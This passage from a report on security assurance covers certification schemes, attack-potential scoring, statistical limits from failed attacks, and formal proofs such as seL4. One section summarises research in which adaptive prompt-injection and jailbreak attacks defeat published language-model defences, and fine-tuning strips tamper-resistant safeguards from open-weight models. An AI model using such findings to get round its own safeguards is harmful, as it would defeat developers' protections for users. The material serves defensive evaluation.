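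### Limiting the attacker instead of listing attacks

Cryptographers can reason about adaptive attackers without listing attacks. They specify what an attacker can do, then try to show that no attack within those limits has more than a tiny chance of success.

A message authentication code, for example, is a tag that the sender calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the tags differ. Under the standard definition of security, the attacker can read every message, obtain valid tags for messages of their choice, and run any program within a stated limit on computing time, but doesn't have the key. The code is secure if every such attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a valid tag for a new message. The definition therefore covers programs that nobody has written yet. Cohen's result doesn't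 rule this out, because the receiver checks the tag and doesn't have to decide whether the program that sent it is malicious.

The proofs usually assume that an underlying cipher is secure. They show that anyone who could forge tags could also break that cipher. Experts have tried for years to break it and failed, which is strong evidence that it is secure but not proof.

In this setting, the number of possible values helps measure security because an attacker without the key has to search through them. Suppose a car has room for a 32-bit tag, and the attacker can do no better than guess. Each guess has one chance in about 4.3 billion of being right, so at 2,000 guesses a second, a successful forgery would take 25 days of continuous sending on average. Without the tag, the number of possible frames, 2⁷⁵, is a poor measure of security because an attacker can go straight to a harmful one.

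The same reasoning can apply to physical processes. In the water-tank example, suppose an attacker can report any water levels at all but cannot change the flow readings, the controller or the detector. The running sum subtracts 1 cm from each minute's residual and raises an alarm above 5 cm. If the flow meters are accurate and the reported level starts out correct, the hidden error after n minutes can be at most

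n × 1 cm + 5 cm

This holds for every possible series of false level readings, including ones nobody has thought of. The tank overflows only if the error exceeds 15 cm, so a hidden attack needs more than ten minutes to cause an overflow. The operators can use that figure to decide how often to check the tank by other means.

Such a guarantee holds only against attackers with the stated capabilities. If an attacker can also change the flow readings, the limit on the hidden error no longer applies. Authentication would have stopped the RAV4 thieves from forging commands without the cryptographic key, but it would not stop someone who took over a control unit that holds the key. It also can't prevent a suspension attack, in which messages stop arriving.

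Cryptographers have sometimes left important capabilities out of their models of attackers. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a device took to calculate, a method the usual mathematical models didn't cover. An assessor who relies on limits to what an attacker can do therefore needs evidence for those limits, such as how much time, skill and equipment it would take to open the device and read its key.

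## How is resistance to tampering certified today?

Certification schemes are meant to provide evidence that a product resists tampering. An assessor checks the product, or the company that makes it, against a published standard, and a certificate records the result. FIPS 140-3 covers the hardware and software that hold cryptographic keys, Common Criteria covers many kinds of security product, and UN Regulation 155 covers road vehicles. All three involve testing, but none sets a minimum detection rate for unseen attacks.

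### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a system that stores and uses keys, such as a chip that calculates message authentication codes for a car. The US federal standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST took most of the technical requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps the structure of four security levels.

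The table gives the main physical requirements at each level, based on summaries by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and the chip maker AMD (*Physical Security*).

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, and a response when someone opens a cover or door |
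| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

Level 2 requires tamper evidence, which helps only if somebody inspects the device. At Level 3, a module that detects tampering should immediately erase its unprotected keys and other secrets. Attackers can also heat a chip or change its supply voltage to make it malfunction. A Level 3 module must either have built-in protection against such conditions or pass laboratory tests under them, while a Level 4 module must have the built-in protection.

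The vendor hires an accredited, independent laboratory to test the module, and a programme run jointly by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then validates it. The laboratory's methods come from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, which also specifies what evidence the vendor has to provide. ISO/IEC (2025) designed the standard to make testing objective and consistent between laboratories. The scheme's main strength is that two laboratories should therefore reach much the same result when they test the same module.

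The levels are less specific about the attacker. NIST mentions hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and states that the main aim of a security system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. But a level is a list of required features, so a buyer can't use it to determine how much an attack would cost. NIST also warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

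The certificate also covers only the module, and an attacker can send a drone false satellite signals without touching the chip that holds its keys. The required response to tampering may suit a server better than a drone, which could lose the ability to check commands if it erased its keys in flight. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) lists an optional degraded mode for modules that have suffered an error, but that mode would not restore erased keys.

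### Scoring attacks under Common Criteria

A Common Criteria evaluation estimates what an attack requires. The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces and the protection the developer claims it provides. Evaluators look for possible weaknesses, for example by considering how each interface would handle malformed input, and try to exploit them where necessary. They then score the attacks that work.

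The current rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The evaluator adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
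| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information that the developer shares under a confidentiality agreement. An "easy" opportunity means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, while "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack counts as impossible in that environment.

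Suppose a delivery drone stores a secret key for checking commands. The manufacturer has left a maintenance connector active and published its manual online. A technician with a laptop can open the casing and replace the flight software in an afternoon.

The second attack extracts the key from the chip by measuring its electromagnetic signals. It takes a chip specialist and a cryptographer three months, and they need a restricted design document and specialised measuring equipment. They also use up about 50 drones, because opening a chip usually destroys it.

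The last column of the table shows the second attack after the team has published its method and software. A proficient person can now repeat it within a week, with a few drones and the same type of equipment.

| Factor | Maintenance connector | Key extraction | Key extraction after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 4 | 1 |
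| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| Attack potential required | Basic | Beyond High | Basic |

A total of 0–9 counts as Basic, 10–13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 as Moderate, 20–24 as High and 25 or more as Beyond High. The developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, from VAN.1 to VAN.5. A product can pass VAN.5 only if no known working attack on it scores below 25. The limit is 20 for VAN.4, 14 for VAN.3 and 10 for VAN.1 and VAN.2.

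The maintenance connector makes the drone fail at every level, however well the drone protects the key. If the manufacturer disables the connector and the evaluators find no other attack that scores below 25, the drone passes VAN.5. The certificate then means that evaluators looked for attacks within the reach of someone with High attack potential and found none that worked in the intended environment, though such an attack may still exist.

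The drone can still have known weaknesses. The key extraction attack works, but the scheme treats it as a residual vulnerability because it requires more than High attack potential. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test potential weaknesses they judge to be beyond the attacker's assumed ability. Evaluators who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may therefore never try it.

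### How reliable are the points?

Once the team publishes its method, the score for key extraction falls from 29 to 9, even though the drone has not changed. According to the manual, others can create attack tools and share them freely, so later attackers need little expertise. Cheaper equipment can also lower the score. The manual classes power analysis tools as specialised, for instance, and an attack that relies on them would lose four points if they became ordinary household equipment.

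The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. The time scale stops at six months, so a seven-month attack gets the same time score as a ten-year attack. Weaknesses can be more serious together than their separate scores suggest, because one may make another easier to exploit.

Even the manual's own worked example is inconsistent with its rating table. In the example, a terminal uses a numeric code of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit codes without repeats, and removing the 14 rising and falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal effectively allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker would need about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack one point and calls it below Basic, but the table counts everything from 0 to 9 as Basic,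 and the terminal fails under either rating.

The score does not include the attacker's motivation. The manual discusses motivation separately and describes it as hard to turn into a probability of attack. A score of 29 therefore does not mean that an attack is unlikely if the target is valuable enough for a state to spend three months on it.

Despite these weaknesses, a score gives a buyer more information than the phrase "tamper-resistant". It indicates what kind of attacker the evaluators considered, and another laboratory can check each of the five judgements behind it. Specialist guidance can make those judgements more consistent. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, applies the method to devices in protective enclosures, including the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. It supports EUCC,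 the EU's Common Criteria scheme.

### A certified chip with a hidden flaw

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed how to recover a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. He measured the electromagnetic signals from its Infineon chip while it calculated digital signatures. The duration of one step varied slightly with a secret number, and this variation revealed enough to work out the key. An attacker would need to open the device and use equipment costing around €10,000.

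Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Some affected products had also passed FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. NIST's main change in FIPS 140-3 was to add requirements on non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a chip's signals. Those requirements may make laboratories more likely to find such flaws, but the Common Criteria evaluations already covered this type of attack and still missed the flaw.

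### Risk analysis for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 assesses both the vehicle and how its manufacturer manages security. In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs approval under it to sell a new model. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. It does not apply to drones, industrial controllers or software agents.

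The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding, treating and monitoring risks. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type, which requires it to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works.

The assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex to the regulation, which include false satellite signals, malicious CAN messages, floods on the CAN bus, and tampering with software updates. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It may run these tests with the manufacturer, which makes them less independent than a laboratory evaluation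 under the other two schemes.

Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle security, to organise this work. The regulation does not require it and mentions it only as an example of what the authority's staff should know. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a vehicle security company, recommends building the management system on the standard and analysing each vehicle type against the regulation's list of threats.

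In such an analysis, engineers work out how an attacker could cause harm, rate how feasible each route is and how serious the harm would be, and combine the two ratings into a risk level. One way to rate feasibility is by attack potential, and the manual for No Magic's modelling software includes a template for this. A low attack potential score means high feasibility. For example, if thieves can buy a ready-made device that plugs into the wiring behind a headlight, they need little time or skill, so the route is highly feasible and the manufacturer should address it early.

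Vehicle risk analysis resembles a Common Criteria evaluation, but a product can fail on an independent evaluator's score in Common Criteria, while the manufacturer's own score in a vehicle risk analysis helps decide which risks to treat first. The vehicle scheme covers the whole vehicle and the servers that support it, but engineers can rate only the attack routes they have thought of.

Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues write in *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that current risk analysis in the industry focuses mainly on threats from outside the vehicle and less on what an intruder can do once inside. They illustrate this with an attack on a Tesla that began with a rogue Wi-Fi access point. The attackers exploited flaws in the car's web browser and operating system. They were then able to replace the software of the gateway to the CAN bus because the gateway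 checked only the name of the update file. From there, they could interfere with the brakes and steering. A risk analysis that considered only the Wi-Fi connection would have missed most of these steps.

### Is there a minimum for unseen attacks?

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have measures to detect and prevent attacks on their vehicles. It sets no detection rate or false-positive rate, and does not require testing on attack families held out of the training data. Each approval authority adopts its own minimum performance levels and must upload them to a secure UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them, so that other authorities can comment.

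Authorities could therefore accept different levels of protection, although the regulation has a procedure for agreeing on a common interpretation. In its document *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili) set out its own procedures, one for certifying the manufacturer and another for approving the vehicle.

Kalli Valappil and colleagues, some of whom work for the car supplier Bosch, read the regulation as requiring a system that detects and prevents intrusions. For their own system, they chose patterns and rules over anomaly detection because they were concerned about accuracy and complexity. That may be sensible for a car, but it shows that a manufacturer could try to meet the requirement with a detector that recognises only attacks its engineers anticipated. They also point out that the industry's standard software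 for collecting security events cannot confirm that an intruder is present.

None of the other standards provides a detection rate across unknown attacks. FIPS 140-3 and ISO/IEC 19790 require some modules to have particular mechanisms for detecting physical tampering. Common Criteria scores the attacks that evaluators find. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage risk and leaves the choice of detector to the manufacturer.

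### Expiry, surveillance and re-evaluation

Certification bodies limit how long they rely on a result because attacks improve. The Swedish body recommends that evaluators search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass between their search and the final report. EUCC certificates normally last for no more than five years. NIST keeps a historical list of modules that US agencies should not rely on when buying equipment, and reviews the standard at least every five years.

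The vehicle scheme has the most continuous supervision. A manufacturer's certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles after their first registration, keep its risk assessment current, and respond to new threats within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, it must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protection still works. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

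This handles falling scores well, because someone has to notice when a difficult attack becomes easy, but it is weaker against attacks that nobody has noticed. A manufacturer whose detector misses an attack may truthfully report that it has seen no new attacks. Repeated evaluations can also miss attacks, as the 14-year-old flaw in the Infineon chips suggests. Withdrawing a certificate does not repair devices already in use, and owners cannot update the software on a YubiKey.

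Supervision may also become harder once production ends. Under the regulation, manufacturers are expected to manage security until no vehicle of the type is in use, which could take decades. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists a request to a UN working party for guidance on the legal basis for duties after production ends and on which authority those duties concern.

### What is missing for autonomous systems?

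PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, looked for ways to validate the security of automated transport that uses AI. In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues described a typical system and identified what needs protection. The system includes the vehicle, roadside equipment, a remote control centre, and the place where developers collect training data and release updates. They also reviewed attacks on sensors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a learned model give a wrong answer. They aimed to select threats for later security tests, so the work prepares for an assessment but is not a certification scheme.

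Their list of data to protect includes sensor readings and the code of AI software. It has no separate entry for training data or a model's learned values, even though the system description includes the repository that holds the training data. Regulation 155's list of threats does not name training data or learned models either. A careful manufacturer would still have to consider them as "other relevant" risks, but an authority has no specific item to check.

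Existing security measures can protect a learned model from some tampering. For example, a digital signature lets a car reject a model file that somebody has changed since the manufacturer signed it. But if an attacker corrupts the training data beforehand, the manufacturer signs a model that already contains the attacker's change. The signature check then succeeds, even if the signing key is protected by a certified module that works as intended.

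Sensor inputs create another gap because an attacker can change the scene in front of a camera without entering the system. An evaluator could use Common Criteria's points to score an attack in which a sticker makes a car misread a road sign. But fixing that weakness may be harder than disabling a maintenance connector. If the developer retrains the model to ignore the sticker, a different design may still work. Similarly, after Hutzelmann and colleagues adjusted a detector to catch one steering attack, they found a new one that it missed.

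Frequent updates are a problem for any certificate tied to one version. If an evaluation takes six months and the developer retrains the model every month, the model in service will be six versions newer than the one the laboratory tested by the time the certificate arrives. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* describes several routes for revalidating a changed module, including a vendor update and a full submission. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's technical performance in cyber security, and the authority decides whether to require more tests. It is hard to tell in advance whether retraining is such a change, because a small change to the training data can alter how the model responds to unusual inputs.

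Newer rules cover some of these gaps. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems. The requirements apply to training data as well as finished models, and developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They describe good practice but do not set a minimum attack-potential score.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, calls for high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. It sets no detection rate, and it does not apply directly to vehicles or drones that come under EU approval rules for road vehicles and aviation. But the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components for those products.

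## What can attack tests and proofs establish about a system?

An attack test shows how well a system withstood the attackers and methods used in the test. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only if its assumptions hold in the real system.

### An upper limit from failed attacks

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to take over a delivery drone and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is

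(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 0.99%, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. For n failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 failures to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million. A single success among the 300 attempts would raise it to about 1.6%.

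The calculation depends heavily on the results being independent. If testers try ten methods 30 times each, and each method gives the same result every time, they have only ten independent results and the upper limit is 26%.

Like Good–Turing estimation, the calculation assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. The 1% limit therefore does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who can look for a method that works and use it every time.

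An attacker may also be able to keep trying, so a success rate per attempt means little unless the assessor knows how many attempts the attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the drone locks its control link after five failures, the chance is about 5%.

### Can anyone show that a system is secure?

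Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of observations can show that it is secure, because the attack that defeats it may not have happened yet. The claim "This drone is insecure" can therefore never be refuted, even if every attack tried so far has failed.

Herley is mainly concerned with claims that a security measure is necessary. To refute "No drone is secure without measure X", someone would have to find a secure drone that lacks X, but no observation can show that a drone is secure. Herley's own example is a six-letter password he had used at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe. New attacks can therefore add measures to a list of requirements, but no observation can remove one, and nobody has a sound way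 to rank them. Certification schemes could accumulate requirements for the same reason.

One reply, suggested in a reader's comment below Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), is that we can still judge how secure one thing is relative to another. Herley had considered this. Passengers have the same experience with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't refute the claim that lifeboats improve safety. However, he accepts that such a claim becomes testable if it states when the measure should make a visible difference. For example, "Drones that check message tags obey fewer forged commands" is testable because an experimenter can send forged commands to drones with and without the check.

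A second reply is to state the attacker's budget, as certification does with attack potential. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a safe rated TL-15, which means it withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The claim is false if an expert opens the safe in ten minutes with those tools, and it remains unproven even if several experts fail. But a buyer can compare the 15 minutes with the time a guard takes to arrive.

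The budget can also be a sum of money. In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new flaw in it. If a manufacturer publicly offers $100,000 for a working attack on its drone and nobody claims the money, finding an attack probably costs more than that, at least for people who know about the offer and are willing to sell to the manufacturer. The inference is weak if few researchers own the drone or another buyer pays more.

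The price of an attack depends on demand as well as difficulty. In October 2025, Apple raised its top reward for attacks on its devices to $2 million. An equally difficult attack on an obscure industrial controller might sell for far less, because fewer buyers would want it.

### Defences re-tested by attackers who adapt

Research on adversarial examples has the longest record of defences that passed their first tests and then failed against adaptive attackers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, and that Athalye and colleagues later circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. *TriShieldRAG*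 (2026) concludes from this history that the attacker in a test must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models. They re-tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers the developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

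Attacks from a public benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against two of the prompt injection defences, while adaptive attacks had success rates above 95%. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

These results refute the claim that the defences are robust, but they don't show how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. They argue that a defence that fails after a day of attack from a cluster of processors should not count as secure in the way a cipher does. Such a defence could still be useful against an attacker with only a laptop, but that would need a separate test.

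Defences also performed worse in newer tests when attackers took them into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two lightweight defences for software agents that read web pages as images. An agent's accuracy under attack was about 40% with either defence when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker knew, accuracy fell to 8.3% with one defence and 12.1% with the other. The test used only 60 pages, but the falls are larger than the stated margins of error. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a privacy defence reduced an attack's AUROC to 0.548, little better than guessing, but an adapted attack reached 0.694.

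*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) provides a counterexample in which a defence remained effective against two adaptive attacks. However, the defence's developers ran the test themselves, and two attacks are a small sample. Developers can overlook an attack even when they search carefully. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), one team tested several changes to a standard attack but never combined the two that together exposed a weakness.

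Researchers may be more likely to publish an attack that works, so the failure rate among re-tested defences is a poor estimate of the rate for defences in general. These failures are still good evidence that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading.

### Safeguards meant to survive changes to a model

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) can undo this.

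Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that would survive. Their method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks while it trains the model, and looks for weights that minimise

a × average loss after a simulated attack + b × loss on harmless tasks

The first loss is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and the second is low if the model remains useful. The numbers a and b determine how much each loss counts.

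In the main experiment, the safeguard was meant to suppress hazardous knowledge. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. LLMU and RMU are earlier methods, and the last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Safeguard | Harmless questions | Biosecurity questions before attack | Biosecurity questions after attack |
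|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR appeared to withstand tampering far better than the earlier methods, but the model lost some general ability. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the current version claims hundreds.

Qi and colleagues re-tested the published TAR model under TAR's own threat model, which allows the attacker only to fine-tune. They ran three of the original attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, accuracy varied widely between runs, and the most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the accuracy of the model without a safeguard. A second safeguard, RepNoise, also failed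 in some repeats of its developers' own test.

Qi and colleagues also criticised how the original paper counted attacks. The version they examined listed 28 adversaries, but 20 of them used the same approach and data with different settings, so the count overstated the variety of attacks tested. An average over such a list can also hide one attack that works very well.

In *TamperBench*, the latest benchmark, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added safeguards, and searched 40 settings for each combination. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, a model could appear dangerous even though the attack had badly damaged its general abilities. When the search considered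 harmfulness alone, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on the general test even before tampering, compared with 0.45 without TAR. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, though preliminary tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

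The conclusion an attack test supports also depends on the stated attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned two safeguards against a much weaker attack that used less training and few harmful examples. Booster, one of the two, reduced the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, neither safeguard brought any model below 0.82. These results support the claim that Booster protects the first model from the weak attack, but not that the model is tamper-resistant in general.

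Another approach is to remove hazardous text from the training data, which leaves less knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. *TamperBench* focuses on safeguards that make a model refuse requests, so its results don't establish whether removing hazardous text works better.

Even complete resistance to fine-tuning would not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with fewer resources than retraining it would take. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards improve basic safety but leave harmful knowledge in the model.

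### The seL4 kernel

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so it does not depend on a sample of attacks. The best-known example in system security is the proof about seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do with a computer's memory and devices).

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the first proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. They wrote a specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification does not allow. A computer program checked every step.

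The result rules out classes of error in the kernel, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, whatever input an attacker sends. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission. Researchers also extended the results from the C code to the machine code for some processors, so the results for those processors no longer depend on the compiler being correct.

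### A helicopter under attack

DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to isolate the programs on its mission computer from one another, so that a fault in the camera software, for example, could not spread to more important functions.

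Kevin Hartnett's Quanta Magazine article *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* describes a test of a helicopter's computer system in the summer of 2015. The testers had six weeks and started with access to one part of the system, whereas a real attacker would first have to gain that access. They could not get from there to the flight controls.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a later test. During a flight in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

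The proof and the tests support each other. Six weeks of failed attempts alone would be modest evidence, because better testers might have succeeded. The proof gives a reason to expect other testers to fail too if they rely on an error in the kernel's code. The tests covered the assembled aircraft, including its configuration and the many programs that nobody had fully verified.

### The assumptions behind the proof

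The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as modelled. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let a program infer protected data from tiny differences in timing. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover timing, so it cannot exclude such leaks even though every step is correct.

Herley's asymmetry applies to these assumptions. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But no observation will reveal a mistaken assumption that they can, so engineers may keep maintaining protection they don't need. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. An attack on a verified system would then show which assumption to change.

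The specification may also omit something important. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates several questions that people often combine under "correctness", including whether the code matches its specification, whether the specification reflects the stated requirement, and whether the finished system suits its real purpose. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification. They don't show that the engineers gave each program on the helicopter the right permissions, or that the flight software responds sensibly to every command it is allowed to receive.

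Data can make a system fail even if nobody has changed its code. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated the program months earlier and treated the new file only as data. A drone's mission file or learned model could be dangerous in the same way.

An attacker with physical access can undermine the proof altogether by replacing the mission computer, and seL4 with it, or by rewiring the motors to bypass the kernel. An attacker can also transmit false satellite signals from the ground. The receiver then reports a wrong position, and the kernel delivers that report as the specification requires.

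### What has been proved about learned detectors

Nobody can fully specify what counts as an attack, so proofs about learned detectors usually cover a narrower property, such as whether small changes to an input can alter the detector's output. Zaro's exact search for changes that would keep the tree models from raising an alarm produced proofs of this kind.

A simple detector for the invented vehicle shows how such a proof works. Suppose it calculates

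score = 0.01 × messages per second − 0.02 × command value − 5

and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. For floods of 1,000 to 3,000 messages a second with command values from 0 to 63, the lowest possible score is

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 63 − 5 = 3.74

This calculation proves the detector catches every flood in that range, including combinations nobody has recorded. The harmful command from earlier, with value 200 at 120 messages a second, scores −7.8 and raises no alarm. The proof is still correct because that command lies outside the range it covers.

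A verifier can track the lowest and highest possible values through a neural network, layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the final range may be too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this but can be too slow to use on large networks.

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no alteration can change the answer if its total size is less than

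σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.58. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the verifier can limit by the same kind of calculation as for the 300 failed attacks.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that, for images, the distance a proof guarantees is typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the proof method requires a lot of computation. Other proofs limit the damage from corrupted training data, but only if the attacker corrupts no more than a fixed amount of it.

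The guarantee also applies to wrong answers. If a detector classifies a new kind of attack as benign, smoothing may prove that it will keep doing so when the attack changes slightly. None of these proofs gives a detection rate for unseen attack families, because a new family may not be close to any example they cover.

### Secure boot and remote attestation

A proof or a test result is useful to an operator only if the device runs the software that the researchers examined. Secure boot and remote attestation help check that it does.

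With secure boot, a small program in read-only memory starts first and checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. If somebody has altered a signed program, its signature no longer matches and the device does not run it.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a device has started. In a common design, each program is reduced to a hash, a short value that serves as its fingerprint, before it runs. A protected chip combines these hashes into a running record:

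new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, changes the final record. The operator sends the device a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. If the chip and its key are sound, a valid signature and a record that matches the expected value show that the device started with approved software.

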